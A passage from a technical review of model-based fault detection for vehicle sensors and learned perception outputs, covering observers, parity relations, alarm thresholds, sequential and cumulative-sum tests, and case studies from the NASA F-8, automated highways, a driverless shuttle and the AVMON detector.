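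| Time since the switch (s) | Innovation (m) | Normalised square | Error of the observer's estimate after correction (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 80 | 0.100 |
| 0.05 | 0.400 | 51 | 0.180 |
| 0.10 | 0.320 | 33 | 0.244 |
| 0.15 | 0.256 | 21 | 0.295 |
| 0.20 | 0.205 | 13 | 0.336 |
| 0.25 | 0.164 | 8.6 | 0.369 |
| 0.30 | 0.131 | 5.5 | 0.395 |
| 1.00 | 0.006 | 0.01 | 0.495 |

Each correction moves the estimate a fifth of the remaining way towards the wrong line, which reduces the innovation by a fifth. After six updates the innovation is below the threshold and the alarm stops. One second after the switch, the residual shows no sign of the fault, but the observer's estimate of the car's position is still half a metre off.

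Monitoring software can store the alarm so that it stays on. That would be enough to report the jump, but the residual still does not show when the fault ends. If the network returns to the correct line after 0.3 seconds, the innovation swings to −0.37 metres, and the correct estimate sets off a second alarm.

A gradual error may never trigger the alarm at all. If the offset estimate drifts by 20 centimetres per second, each frame adds one centimetre to the innovation and each correction removes a fifth of it, so the innovation levels off at 5 centimetres. With this gain, only a drift faster than 60 centimetres per second would push the innovation past the threshold. Within five seconds, the drift of 20 centimetres per second carries the observer's estimate almost a metre from the true value.

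No choice of gain prevents the observer from absorbing a constant offset error. Its estimate can settle only when the corrections stop, and with any nonzero gain they stop only when the innovation is zero. Nyberg and Frisk found the same effect in a linearised aircraft model with five state variables. A constant fault in the altitude sensor fades from their residual, and they note that this is unavoidable. Altitude in their model corresponds to lane offset in the car's.

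Chen reports that researchers at a 1993 fault-diagnosis conference in Toulouse disagreed about how to interpret such fading. Chen argued that only the fault's effect on the residual disappears, and rejected the explanation that the fault stops affecting the system. A car that steers by the observer's estimate would still be half a metre out of position after the residual fades.

Other errors leave a residual that doesn't fade completely. Suppose an observer uses both the heading and offset outputs, with a gain of 0.2 for each, and a knock turns the camera by one degree. The heading innovation fades to zero as the observer's heading estimate converges to the wrong value. But the measured offsets don't drift as this heading implies they should, so the offset innovation settles at −11 centimetres. The observer's offset estimate ends up 11 centimetres too far left, even though the network's offset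 output is correct throughout.

### Ways to keep the fault visible

Engineers recognised early that an observer can track well but raise alarms poorly. *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* (1975) covered both filters designed to be sensitive to failures and statistical tests on the innovations of ordinary filters. These tests can use the pattern across several innovations as well as the size of each one. In normal operation, as Chen notes, the innovations of a Kalman filter are white noise, so one gives no information about the next. A run such as 0.50, 0.40, 0.32 with no change of sign is therefore suspicious even after its values have dropped below the threshold.

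The simplest change to the observer itself is a lower gain. With a gain of 0.05 instead of 0.2, the half-metre error takes 24 updates, or 1.2 seconds, to fall below the threshold, and the slow drift produces a lasting innovation of 20 centimetres, enough for an alarm. But a lower gain also magnifies the effect of model errors. If the car slips sideways at a steady angle of 0.01 radians, the model is wrong by 1.25 centimetres per frame, which produces an innovation of 6 centimetres at the higher gain and 25 centimetres at the lower one. At the lower gain, the slip alone would therefore set off a false alarm. The observer would also recover more slowly from a bad starting value.

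For the pendulum on a cart, the residual's response to a constant error in the cart's position fades in the same way. Chen passes the observer's residual through a filter with the transfer function 1/(s + 0.01), which acts nearly as a running sum with a memory of about 100 seconds. In a 15-second simulation, the filtered residual followed the fault satisfactorily. The response to a constant fault would still fade, but over minutes. The filter also gradually amplifies any small constant error in the residual, by up to a hundredfold.

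The observer can also reject outlying measurements. If the innovation is too large, it skips the correction and relies on its prediction. In the lane example, the estimate then stays where it was and the innovation remains at 0.5 metres. This protects against jumps, but not against a drift that never produces a large innovation. It also depends on the observer's estimate being correct when the disagreement begins. On ispace's first lander, the estimate was wrong, and the software permanently excluded a working range finder.

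A Kalman filter has a partial safeguard against such a permanent lockout, because P grows by Q with every skipped correction. Suppose the filter rejects an offset whenever ε exceeds 7.2, which corresponds to the 0.15-metre threshold in normal running. After about 13 seconds without a correction, S is large enough for a half-metre innovation to pass the test. The gain has by then risen to 0.93, so if the network is still following the tar, the estimate jumps 46 centimetres towards it in a single frame.

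Instead of skipping measurements, a designer can run a parallel observer that never receives the suspect sensor's measurements. In the design Nyberg and Frisk describe, the observer estimates the state from the other sensors and predicts the suspect sensor's output, which is then compared with the actual measurement. A fault in the suspect sensor therefore can't corrupt the prediction, and a constant error leaves a constant residual. Banks of such observers, each leaving out a different sensor, also help isolate faults.

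An observer that leaves out the suspect sensor needs the remaining sensors to determine whatever that sensor measures. Nyberg and Frisk recommend checking whether each state variable influences, directly or through others, at least one of the measurements that the observer still receives. In the lane model, heading affects offset, so an observer that receives only offsets and the gyroscope signal can estimate the heading and reveal that a knock has turned the camera. Heading measurements do not determine offset, however, so an observer without the camera's offset needs a separate position source. Leaving out a sensor also makes the estimate noisier, even when that sensor is healthy.

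The last option is to add the fault to the state and estimate it. A constant heading bias b follows b(k+1) = b(k), and the network's heading is modeled as the true heading plus b. The observer can then correct for the bias as well as detect it. But the innovation returns to zero once the estimate of b is correct, so the alarm has to be based on that estimate instead. Nyberg and Frisk use the same construction for the opposite purpose, making a residual insensitive to one fault so that it responds only to others.

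This method needs an assumption about how the fault behaves over time, and each extra unknown makes the other estimates less certain. The estimate of b will also include the effect of any other cause that produces the same measurements. For example, a steady sideways slip angle produces the same measurements as a heading bias of equal size and opposite sign. This method, too, needs a separate position source for the lane offset.

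### Observers that ignore unknown inputs

Slip, wind and unknown road curvature raise the innovation even when the network has no fault. An unknown input observer produces an estimate whose error decays to zero regardless of these influences. According to Chen, work on such observers began in 1975, and Watanabe and Himmelblau applied them to sensor faults in 1982.

The design starts from a model in which an unknown input s moves the state in a known direction E:

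x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + E s(k)

The designer looks for a matrix M for which J = I − M C satisfies J E = 0. Multiplying the model by J removes the unknown input:

J x(k+1) = J A x(k) + J B u(k)

The observer runs this reduced model and adds M y to the result, which restores the complete state because x = J x + M C x. It uses the model only for the part of the state that the unknown input does not disturb, and takes the rest directly from the measurements.

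Chen proved that two conditions are necessary and sufficient for such an observer to exist. First, each independent unknown input must affect the measurements immediately and in a way that distinguishes it from the others (rank(CE) = rank(E)), so there can be no more independent unknown inputs than independent measurements. Second, once the unknown inputs' effects are removed, any part of the state that the measurements do not reveal must decay to zero on its own, or the observer's estimate of that part could stay wrong forever.

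An observer can exist without providing a useful test. If the road's curvature is unknown, both conditions for its existence hold, but the observer takes the heading directly from the network, and only the offset innovation remains as a check. The test also can't use the gyroscope, because yaw rate and curvature appear in the same equation, and without the gyroscope, it can't check for images that arrive late.

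An observer exists again when the sideways slip is unknown, but like a parity relation, it can't detect offset errors, because it has to take the offset directly from the network. Chen expects sensor faults to normally stay visible because they enter the residual directly, but here decoupling the residual from the slip cancels that direct path.

The method can work well when the direction of the disturbance is known and differs from that of the fault. Chen simulated ten hours of operation in a chemical reactor with a heat exchanger and treated the nonlinear reaction term as an unknown input. One of two observers used the signals for the incoming chemical, and the other used the signal for the cooling water. After four hours, Chen introduced a fault in one of three inputs, ranging from 2 per cent for the cooling water to 20 per cent for the incoming chemical. The residuals were almost zero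 before the fault and clearly indicated afterwards which group of inputs was affected. They still indicated the affected group when the simulated reactor's parameters differed from those in the observers.

The reactor was a favourable case because E came directly from its equations. Chen acknowledges that E is usually unknown for modelling errors, so designers have to estimate an approximate direction. A camera network has a further limit, because low sun or worn paint can disturb both of its outputs in ways that vary from scene to scene. Decoupling the residual from all of these disturbances would also remove the perception errors it is supposed to detect.

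### How observers and parity relations correspond

For the lane offset with known heading, a line of algebra connects the innovation r to the parity residual r₁, the change in offset minus the drift that the heading implies. With gain g,

r(k+1) = (1 − g) r(k) + r₁(k+1)

If g is 1, the two residuals are identical. The observer then has its pole at zero and removes any initial error in one step. Engineers call an observer "deadbeat" if its error reaches zero in a finite number of steps. With a gain of 0.2, the innovation is the latest parity residual plus 0.8 times the one before, 0.64 times the one before that, and so on. The half-metre jump produces a single pulse in r₁, which the observer stretches over many frames, so in this sense it delays the fading rather than causing it.

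Patton and Chen (1991), in *Robust Fault Detection Using Eigenstructure Assignment*, derived a more general correspondence, in which a deadbeat observer whose residuals are unaffected by disturbances gives a parity relation over two consecutive samples. The result requires the combinations of state variables that enter the residual to be left eigenvectors of A − GC with eigenvalue zero. If the designer instead makes the disturbance directions right eigenvectors, the disturbance still cancels, but the residual may no longer correspond to a parity relation. In their second example, each residual then depends on earlier residuals, so the effect of a measurement never fully disappears. Chen's thesis describes the residual of any other observer as a deadbeat residual passed through an additional filter.

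This filter is the main practical advantage of an observer. If the offset estimates scatter independently by 5 centimetres, r₁ scatters by 7.1 centimetres. The innovation with a gain of 0.2 scatters by only 5.3 centimetres, even though it keeps a jump visible for longer. In Gustafsson's simulation of an electric motor, noise badly disturbed plain parity residuals even at a signal-to-noise ratio of 221. But Gustafsson also showed that a parity relation can take the noise covariances into account, and concluded that Kalman and parity residuals are more or less equivalent over the same window. An observer filters with one stored estimate and a few multiplications per frame, without a long record of measurements.

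Designers can also place the poles to suit the expected fault. Poles close to one suppress more noise and keep slow faults in the residual for longer, but they also keep model errors there. Nyberg and Frisk add that heavier low-pass filtering makes the residual respond more slowly to a new fault. Control engineers usually favour fast observers. A common rule, given by the engineering society IEEE, is to make the observer's poles three to five times faster than the slowest poles of the controlled system so that the estimate converges quickly. If a fault monitor uses this rule unchanged, its estimate will also converge quickly on a wrong lane line.

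## How is the alarm threshold chosen, and what does the choice assume?

The alarm in the observer example sounded when the innovation exceeded 0.15 metres. A lower threshold would have kept the alarm on for longer and revealed slower drifts, but ordinary noise would also have crossed it more often. Designers choose the threshold by treating the alarm as a statistical test between two hypotheses, "no fault" and "fault". For a given residual, lowering the threshold reduces missed alarms, where a fault goes undetected, but increases false alarms, where the alarm sounds without a fault. Reducing both requires better measurements, a better model or more time.

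Nyberg and Frisk describe a test by its power function,

β(θ) = P(T > J | θ)

where T is the quantity tested, J the threshold and θ the size of the fault. At θ = 0 the function gives the probability of a false alarm, and everywhere else the probability of detection. Engineers can derive it on paper only in simple cases. Otherwise they simulate thousands of records for each fault size, or collect measurements from a machine with a deliberately introduced fault. A fair comparison of two tests sets both to the same false-alarm probability. Nyberg and Frisk do this at 0.003 for a simple model with one uncertain parameter, and find that a test on an estimate of the parameter detects changes of every size more often than a test on squared prediction errors.

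The right balance depends on how much harm each mistake does. Chow tried to find the decision rule with the lowest expected loss, given the prior probability of each fault. The best rule was impossible to compute in practice, so the thesis develops approximations to it.

### False alarms per hour

At 20 camera frames per second, with one test per frame, there are 72,000 tests an hour. A Gaussian residual is more than three standard deviations from zero with a probability of 0.0027, so a three-sigma threshold gives about 194 false alarms an hour, or one every 19 seconds. Reducing this to one false alarm in 1,000 hours requires a probability of 1 in 72 million per test. If the residuals are independent and Gaussian, the threshold must then be about 5.7 standard deviations. For the three-frame parity residual, which has a standard deviation of 12.2 centimetres, this is about 70 centimetres.

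| Threshold (standard deviations) | Threshold (cm) | False alarms per hour | Chance that a 40 cm jump crosses it in the first frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 3,300 | 90% |
| 3 | 37 | 194 | 60% |
| 4 | 49 | 4.6 | 23% |
| 5 | 61 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 5.7 | 70 | 0.001 | 0.8% |

At the highest threshold, the test would almost always miss the 40-centimetre jump. Even one false alarm in 1,000 hours may be too many for a manufacturer, because a million cars each driven for an hour a day would produce 1,000 false alarms daily.

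The table counts frames above the threshold. Successive three-frame residuals share two of their three offsets, so they are not independent, and one bad offset can push several of them over the threshold. This dependence does not change the average number of frames above the threshold, but those frames come in clusters, so a driver would notice fewer separate alarms.

### The chi-square test

With the normalised innovation squared, ε, one threshold can cover the offset and heading innovations together. Its chi-square distribution has m degrees of freedom, where m is the number of measurements. The designer chooses an acceptable false-alarm probability α per frame and sets the threshold J so that

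P(χ²ₘ > J) = α

For the three-sigma probability of 0.0027, the threshold J is 9 with one measurement and 11.8 with two. Limiting false alarms to one in 1,000 hours requires a threshold of 32.2 with one measurement and 36.2 with two. In the observer example, an alarm set at 32.2 would sound for only three frames after the half-metre error began.

Designers can also sum ε over N frames and compare the total with a chi-square distribution that has Nm degrees of freedom. This averages out some noise, but squaring discards the sign of each innovation. Suppose twenty innovations in a row all equal +1 standard deviation. Each gives an ε of 1, the average for a healthy sensor, so the total of 20 is unremarkable. The sum of the innovations themselves, however, is 4.5 times the standard deviation of such a sum, which would be very unusual for noise.

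### Adding up the evidence

The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, keeps the signs. After each frame, software computes how probable the residual would be with a fault and without one, and adds the logarithm of the ratio to a running sum. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and a fault that shifts the residual by μ, the sum is

S(n) = Σ (μ/σ²)(r(k) − μ/2)

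The designer sets two limits from the acceptable probabilities of a false alarm, P_F, and a missed alarm, P_M:

declare a fault if S(n) ≥ ln((1 − P_M)/P_F)

declare no fault if S(n) ≤ ln(P_M/(1 − P_F))

Between the limits, the software waits for another frame. If both probabilities are 1 in 10,000, the limits are +9.2 and −9.2.

Suppose the difference between the camera's offset and an offset from satellite positioning and a map has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, with independent errors from frame to frame, and the designer wants to detect a constant bias of 10 centimetres to the left. With the bias present, the sum rises by 0.5 per frame on average and reaches the upper limit after about 18 frames, or 0.9 seconds. A test with the same error probabilities but a fixed number of frames would need 56. No other test with these error probabilities needs fewer frames on average. Any lasting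 shift above μ/2, here 5 centimetres, makes the sum rise on average towards the upper limit, even if the shift is smaller than the bias the designer had in mind.

The sequential test chooses between a fault that was there from the first frame and no fault at all. A monitor that runs all day faces a different problem, because the fault may begin at any time. If the software simply kept adding, an hour of normal driving would take the sum to about −36,000, and a later fault would need an hour to bring it back to zero. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, avoids this by never letting the sum fall below zero:

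g(k) = max(0, g(k−1) + (μ/σ²)(r(k) − μ/2))

An alarm sounds when g exceeds a threshold h. Nyberg and Frisk derive the formula from the likelihood ratio by replacing the fault's unknown start time with its most likely value. They also give a version that sums squared residuals to detect an increase in noise instead of a shift.

If the residuals are independent, a sum with alarm threshold h runs for an average of at least e^h frames between false alarms. Two sums, one for errors to the left and one for errors to the right, therefore need a threshold of about 18.8 to keep false alarms to one in 1,000 hours. With the 10-centimetre bias, the relevant sum reaches that threshold after roughly 1.9 seconds. A single-frame test with the same false-alarm rate has a threshold of 57 centimetres and would take more than nine hours on average to detect the same bias. The sum has this advantage only when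 the bias lasts. If a jump leaves only two pulses in a three-frame parity residual, the sum stops growing after the second pulse.

Both tests need a value for μ. The generalised likelihood ratio test estimates the size of the fault as well as its starting time j:

G(n) = max over j of [Σ s(k−j) r(k)]² / (2σ² Σ s(k−j)²)

The sums run from frame j to frame n, and s is the signature, the pattern that a fault of size 1 leaves in the residual. For a constant shift, s is always 1. For an observer with a gain of 0.2, a jump in the measurement has the signature 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on, and the test can use this decay. In the earlier example, a 20-centimetre jump gives a first innovation of 3.6 standard deviations. When the test weights the innovations by the signature and adds them up, they come to 6.0 standard deviations. Nearly all of this evidence arrives in the first half-second, so waiting longer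 hardly helps.

The flexibility takes more computing time because every frame adds another possible starting time, so designers usually consider only those within a recent window. Noise is also more likely to resemble some fault, so the threshold has to be higher than for a single known signature. A simplified version fixes the size of the fault and searches only over its starting time. Another approach runs several filters in parallel. *Detection of Abrupt Changes in Dynamic Systems* (Willsky, 1984) covers this approach alongside tests on residuals.

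### The F-8: two sensors and a model

NASA's F-8 was a converted Navy fighter with fly-by-wire controls, meaning that its computers moved the control surfaces by electrical signals. In *Reliable Dual-Redundant Sensor Failure Detection and Identification*, Deckert, Desai and colleagues (1978) aimed to give this aircraft the protection of three sensors of each type while using only two. They argued that the third sensor does little in normal flight except vote. They compared the two sensors to detect a fault, and used a model of the aircraft as the third vote to decide which sensor was wrong.

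Each type of sensor had a failure size, the smallest constant error the system was meant to find. The software averaged the difference between the two sensors' readings over a short window and started the model-based tests when the average exceeded three-quarters of the failure size. This threshold is midway between the full failure size and half of it, an error that was still tolerated. The windows were long enough to put the threshold 3.65 standard deviations from both values, so that a false or missed alarm had a probability of 1 in 10,000.

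The model supplied four kinds of analytical redundancy. The last column of the table gives the time from fault to identification in moderate turbulence in NASA's flight simulator. Sensor 1 had an error of the full failure size, and sensor 2 had a tolerated error 0.4 times that size in the opposite direction.

| Kind | Comparison | Time to identify the faulty sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Rotational kinematics | Turning rates, added up over time, against measured attitude angles | Rate gyros: 2.3 s (roll), 7.3 s (pitch), 8.1 s (yaw) |
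| Translational kinematics | Accelerations, added up, against the measured velocity through the air | Forward accelerometer: 14.5 s |
| Translational dynamics | Measured accelerations against those predicted from stored aerodynamic data | Sideways accelerometer: 1.25 s; angle-of-attack vane: 2.3 s |
| Altitude kinematics | Vertical acceleration, added up twice, against barometric altitude | Vertical accelerometer: 6.4 s; altimeter: 1.2 s |

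The forward accelerometer took longest to test because of the wind. A change in wind speed changes the aircraft's airspeed without a matching acceleration of the aircraft, which looks like an accelerometer fault. Simulated turbulence produced wind accelerations of 3 metres per second squared, twice the error the test was meant to find, for up to six seconds. Deckert and colleagues therefore limited the weight of each residual and reduced all the weights in strong turbulence.

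The software also ran the model tests at regular intervals, without waiting for a disagreement, to catch errors that both sensors shared, such as those from heat in the same part of the aircraft. These checks worked only where a constant error leaves a lasting trace in a residual, which excluded the altimeters and the heading gyros. In simulated thunderstorm turbulence, they cleared every healthy sensor, including those with an error of 0.4 times the failure size. One angle-of-attack vane nearly failed its check, as its sum was beyond the failure limit for 11 seconds and recovered shortly before the software made its decision.

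### Allowing for the worst case

The model tests were sequential probability ratio tests with limits of ±9.2. Deckert and colleagues added a second calculation, the "quality" test, because the plain version treats every lasting shift in a residual as evidence of a fault, although wind, aerodynamic data and tolerated errors in other sensors cause such shifts too. With the signs reversed to match the formulas above, the quality sum for most of the tests is

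Q(n) = Σ (μ(k)/σ²)(m(k) − μ(k)/2 − b(k))

Here μ is the shift that a fault of the standard size would cause, and m is the shift expected from the actual disagreement between the two sensors. The term b is the largest shift that all other error sources combined could cause, given the aircraft's current speed, attitude and manoeuvres. Q is therefore the evidence that should accumulate against the faulty sensor even if every other error made that sensor look healthier. The software normally declared a sensor failed only when both Q and that sensor's own sum had passed 9.2. It also discarded a result if m, weighted over time, was less than twice b, because the other errors might then make the healthy sensor look worse than the faulty one.

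The team used this safeguard on recordings from a real flight, adding artificial faults to nine segments that totaled about nine minutes. In a gentle 23-degree bank, the software took 2.0 seconds to identify a faulty roll-rate gyro, 1.6 seconds for pitch and 3.4 seconds for yaw. In a steep 63-degree bank, the times were 4.7, 34 and 22 seconds. The instruments that measured heading had a known error in steep turns, which affected the residuals. For the first 16 seconds of the steep-turn pitch test, the evidence against the healthy gyro was past the failure limit and stronger than the evidence against the faulty one. The plain test would have removed the wrong sensor, but the quality sum was low, which delayed the decision.

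Near the speed of sound, a shock wave made the readings of healthy Mach meters jump from 0.95 to 1.02. When the team added a fault at that moment, the plain test would again have picked the wrong instrument. The quality test prevented this, but the software never identified the faulty one. The software also failed for 80 seconds to identify a forward accelerometer that failed during the approach to the speed of sound. When the team set a yaw-rate gyro's output to zero, the comparison between the two gyros triggered eight times, and each time the software classified the disagreement as a false alarm.

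The 1978 report records no false identifications in the simulations or the flight data. The flight-data result means less than it seems to, because Deckert and colleagues had adjusted the system until the unaltered recordings produced no alarms. They had to raise the failure size from 0.02 to 0.062 radians per second for the roll-rate gyros and from 0.006 to 0.04 for the pitch and yaw gyros. This was partly because of faulty telemetry electronics rather than the gyros themselves.

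A revised version later flew on the aircraft's own computers, without influencing the controls. Deckert (1983), in *Analytic Redundancy Management Mechanization and Flight Data Analysis*, describes how it merged the two calculations into a single sum for each suspect sensor. For a positive fault, and again with the signs reversed, it is

S(n) = Σ (μ(k)/σ²)(r(k) − μ(k)/2 − E(k))

where E is the worst-case error. Evidence now accumulates only when the residual exceeds half the expected shift plus everything that known imperfections could explain. With artificial faults of 1.5 times the failure size in nearly steady flight, the software isolated the faulty sensor within a second for the gyros, the sideways accelerometer and the angle-of-attack vane, and in about seven seconds for the other two accelerometers.

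Two real failures occurred during the programme. When a contact opened in an angle-of-attack vane, the new software identified the vane as faulty 24 seconds before the aircraft's standard software detected any disagreement. When one of the three flight computers failed and cut off the readings from all the number-one sensors, the new software declared all of those sensors failed within 1.3 seconds.

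The flights lasted about nine hours in total, which Deckert considered too short to measure the rates of false and missed alarms. Nine hours without a false alarm would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that false alarms occur less than once every three hours on average. Showing that they occur less than once every 1,000 hours would take about 3,000 hours without a false alarm.

Deckert concluded that determining whether a slow change in a residual came from a fault or a known error mattered much more than having the best decision rule. Finding those errors took "painstaking and tedious" analysis of flight recordings. In one case, the software had trouble isolating accelerometer faults in tight turns because both Mach meters, which drew air pressure from the same openings, had an equal bias. Deckert warned that an effort on that scale for each aircraft in a fleet would be impractical.

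### What a classical threshold assumes

Four of the assumptions below describe the sensor noise in the standard model of Chow's thesis. The other two concern the model of the machine and how the errors relate to its state. A false-alarm rate calculated in advance is reliable only if all six hold, which for learned estimates is doubtful:

1. **The model is known.** Without a fault, nothing but noise moves the residual away from zero. In the F-8 recordings, one of the aerodynamic coefficients was only about half its stored value.

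2. **The error is zero on average.** A healthy sensor has no lasting bias. In the cumulative sum test for a 10-centimetre bias, a harmless constant error of 6 centimetres makes the sum rise steadily until it crosses the threshold, however high that is.

3. **The covariance is known.** If the noise behind the 70-centimetre threshold is 10 per cent larger than the designer thinks, there will be 18 false alarms in 1,000 hours instead of one.

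4. **Errors are independent in time.** Tests that add up residuals rely on noise in one frame cancelling noise in another. An ordinary error of one standard deviation that happens to last two seconds sets off the cumulative sum alarm just as a real bias would.

5. **The tails are Gaussian.** A threshold of 5.7 standard deviations concerns errors so rare that designers almost never have enough data to count them, so they extrapolate from smaller ones. If one frame in a million contains a gross error of more than 70 centimetres, the result is 72 false alarms in 1,000 hours.

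6. **The error does not depend on the state.** The same average and the same scatter apply at every speed, in every bend and at every position in the lane. The F-8's heading instruments violated this in steep turns, and its Mach meters near the speed of sound.

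## How well does vehicle dynamics check estimates of the vehicle's own position and motion?

Engineers have used motion models on real vehicles to detect position jumps of about ten centimetres and to measure steering faults within a fraction of a second. These experiments tested a commercial lidar product and a car's steering, not the output of a neural network. Several of the studies also show that a wrong vehicle model can easily produce a large residual when the sensor is working correctly.

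### Conventional sensors on an automated highway

In the 1990s, a team at UCLA designed a monitor for the sensors of cars in California's PATH programme, which worked on automated highways. *Fault Detection and Identification With Application to Advanced Vehicle Control Systems* (Douglas, Chung and colleagues, 1997) describes filters for eleven conventional sensors, including those for engine speed, wheel speed and acceleration, and for two conventional actuators, the throttle and the brake. The filters covered only the car's forward motion, bouncing and pitching, so they could not check its position in the lane.

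Each filter was an observer with a gain chosen so that a particular fault pushed the residuals in the same direction however the fault developed over time. A second stage compared the residuals with the known directions and calculated the probability of each fault. The directions were clear only near the conditions the team designed for, driving on a straight road at 25 metres per second. Douglas and colleagues left evaluating the filters to a later report, so their 1997 report gives no detection rates, delays or false-alarm rates.

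A reasonable simplification can make a vehicle model inaccurate. In one team's full suspension model, the car bounces about once per second after a bump, and the bouncing dies away with a time constant of 0.6 seconds. The team simplified the model by assuming that its fastest part settles instantly. The bouncing still died away almost as before when they described the suspension by its force, but it continued forever when they described the same suspension by its length. A filter built on the second version would produce residuals after every bump, even when all sensors were working.

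### Position jumps on a driverless shuttle

Kossen's (2019) master's thesis at Delft, *Fault Diagnosis of Self-Localization in Autonomous Vehicles Using a Model-Based Approach*, tested a motion model on recordings from the WEpods, driverless shuttles with a top speed of 15 kilometres per hour. Closed software from IBEO estimated the shuttles' position by combining lidar scans with a map and with satellite, inertial and wheel measurements. Kossen could see only the software's output, as with a supplier's neural network, but does not describe the software as one.

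The shuttle's estimated position sometimes jumped sideways in a sawtooth pattern without any injected faults, and did so more often later in the day. The path planner then corrected errors that did not exist, which made the shuttle zigzag, and the steward on board had to take over.

Kossen's model ignores tyre forces, which is reasonable at such low speeds:

dx/dt = v cos δ cos θ

dy/dt = v cos δ sin θ

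dθ/dt = v sin δ / l

Here x and y are the position, θ is the heading, v is the wheel speed, and δ is the steering angle, which is equal and opposite at the two axles. Half the distance between the axles is l. An observer with a gain of 0.9 corrected the model using the lidar position.

The first version of the model had a wrong sign in the heading equation, so it turned the wrong way in every bend. The observer kept correcting the heading towards the measurement, so the mistake appeared only as an odd dip in the curve. It became obvious when Kossen switched the correction off. An observer can hide an error in the model just as it hides a fault in a sensor. The model also used the commanded speed at first, but the shuttle accelerated differently from its commands. This produced large residuals whenever it set off, so Kossen used the measured speed instead.

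A steady disagreement of about 20 centimetres remained in part of one recording. Kossen therefore tested the change in the residual, subtracting 0.9 times the previous value from each new one. According to the thesis's equations, this removes the effect of earlier disagreements carried forward by the observer and leaves only the disagreement that arose in each step, much like a parity relation over two samples. A threshold of 0.03, chosen by looking at the data, detected jumps of 9 centimetres or more.

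A second test combined both directions into a Mahalanobis distance, which is the square root of a normalised square like ε. Kossen took the covariance from the uncertainty that the lidar software reported for its own position. Because the residuals were not Gaussian, he set the threshold using Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the probability of large deviations for any distribution with a known covariance. But the reported covariances contained errors, and some produced impossible, complex-valued distances. Kossen repaired the data and divided the threshold by 10,000 to correct the scale, which gave 0.02985, almost the same as the hand-picked value. After this adjustment, the nominal confidence of 99.33 per cent no longer follows from the inequality.

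There was no accurate record of the shuttle's true position. As a reference, Kossen calculated a speed from successive lidar positions and compared it with the satellite receiver's speed. The table gives the number of separate alarms in three five-minute recordings.

| Recording (2019) | Speed comparison (reference) | Change in residual, x / y | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 March | 64 | 1 / 5 | 170 |
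| 6 March | 93 | 39 / 37 | 160 |
| 18 March | 101 | 82 / 25 | 139 |

Kossen divided these counts by the reference count to get "hit rates" of 1.6 to 81 per cent for the change in the residual and 138 to 266 per cent for the Mahalanobis distance. A true detection rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. The surplus alarms may be real jumps that the reference missed, or they may be false, and even equal counts could refer to different events. The recordings therefore show that the model can reveal jumps in a lidar position, but not what share of them it finds.

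In another five-minute recording, chosen because it had no visible jumps, the Mahalanobis test raised no alarms and the simpler test raised a few false ones. By the calculation used for the F-8 flights, five minutes without an alarm is only enough to conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that the Mahalanobis test's false alarms average less than one every 100 seconds.

The check was also not fully independent, because the model took the shuttle's heading from a satellite and inertial unit whose output the lidar software also used. In recordings from 18 March, that unit's own position was constantly off. In live use, however, the model-based tests would not have to wait for the satellite receiver's speed reading, which lagged by about a second and would delay the reference test by the same amount.

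### Odometry and speed

Odometry estimates how far a vehicle has moved and turned since the last frame, from camera images or lidar scans. The wheels and the gyroscope measure the same two quantities, so the residuals need hardly any model:

r₁ = Δŝ − T v

r₂ = Δψ̂ − T ω

Δŝ is the estimated distance travelled during one frame, and Δψ̂ is the estimated rotation. Because the comparison is direct, a constant error leaves a lasting residual, unlike a constant error in lane offset. This matters for a single camera, which cannot determine scale from images alone. If the scale is 4 per cent too large at 25 metres per second, the estimated speed is 1 metre per second too high, and r₁ stays at 5 centimetres per frame for as long as the error lasts.

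The smallest error this test can detect depends on how accurately the wheels measure the car's motion. Kossen notes that a slightly deflated tyre has a smaller diameter and so turns more often over the same distance. A 1 per cent reduction in diameter makes the measured speed 0.25 metres per second too high at 25 metres per second, so the threshold has to allow for at least that much error. On ice, a braked wheel may stop turning while the car keeps sliding. The residual then equals the distance the car travels, even though the odometry being checked is correct.

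Small errors in rotation are more serious because they add up. If the threshold has to allow for a gyroscope error of 0.005 radians per second, odometry with a rotation error of the same size will pass the test. At 25 metres per second, that error will put the car's estimated position more than 6 metres to the side after ten seconds. Good agreement in speed and yaw rate is therefore weak evidence that the position obtained by adding up the movements is accurate.

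Visual-inertial odometry makes a similar comparison at an earlier stage. It combines a camera with gyroscopes and accelerometers, and many versions use the inertial measurements to predict where each tracked point will appear in the next image. The software can discard a point whose normalised innovation is too large. This works well against single bad points, but if a lorry fills most of the image and pulls away slowly, the points on it may all stay within their limits and together shift the estimate in the same direction.

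### Adding a learned correction to the model

Abdo, Bin Malek and colleagues (2024), in *AVMON*, tried to make smaller faults detectable by improving the model's prediction. Their system starts with an extended Kalman filter, which handles nonlinear motion by approximating it with a straight line at each step. An optimisation program tunes the filter's noise matrices Q and R on recorded drives. A neural network with three hidden layers then learns the difference that usually remains between the filter's prediction and the measurement. The residual is

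r = measurement − filter prediction − learned correction

The improvement was largest on a track with bends, where the straight-line approximation is poorest.

| Prediction | Track with bends: average / largest error (m) | Straight track: average / largest error (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Extended Kalman filter | 1.77 / 8.92 | 0.08 / 0.16 |
| With tuned noise matrices | 1.06 / 6.46 | 0.042 / 0.08 |
| With the learned correction as well | 0.16 / 0.49 | 0.03 / 0.05 |

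AVMON calculates a score from recent residuals, giving newer ones more weight, instead of testing each residual by itself. This change detection is meant to ignore brief disturbances, such as those caused by the controller, but still respond quickly to lasting changes in the residuals.

The team tested AVMON on a remote-controlled car, on a drone's flight computer connected to a simulator, and in the driving simulator CARLA. They added false values to satellite positions, inertial measurements and wheel speeds. During the drone missions, AVMON detected every attack on the satellite receiver, the inertial unit and the gyroscope, on average within 0.2 seconds. For the ground vehicle, it detected false position offsets in all the ranges tested, including offsets below one metre. SAVIOR, an earlier detector that combines an extended Kalman filter with a cumulative sum test, detected only offsets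 above five metres.

On the drone, AVMON detected nearly all attacks with a false-positive rate below 1 per cent, while SAVIOR reached the same sensitivity only with a rate above 30 per cent. Even a 1 per cent rate may mean many false alarms. AVMON's calculations had to finish within 0.1-second cycles, so if the rate is per cycle, there could be up to 360 false alarms an hour.

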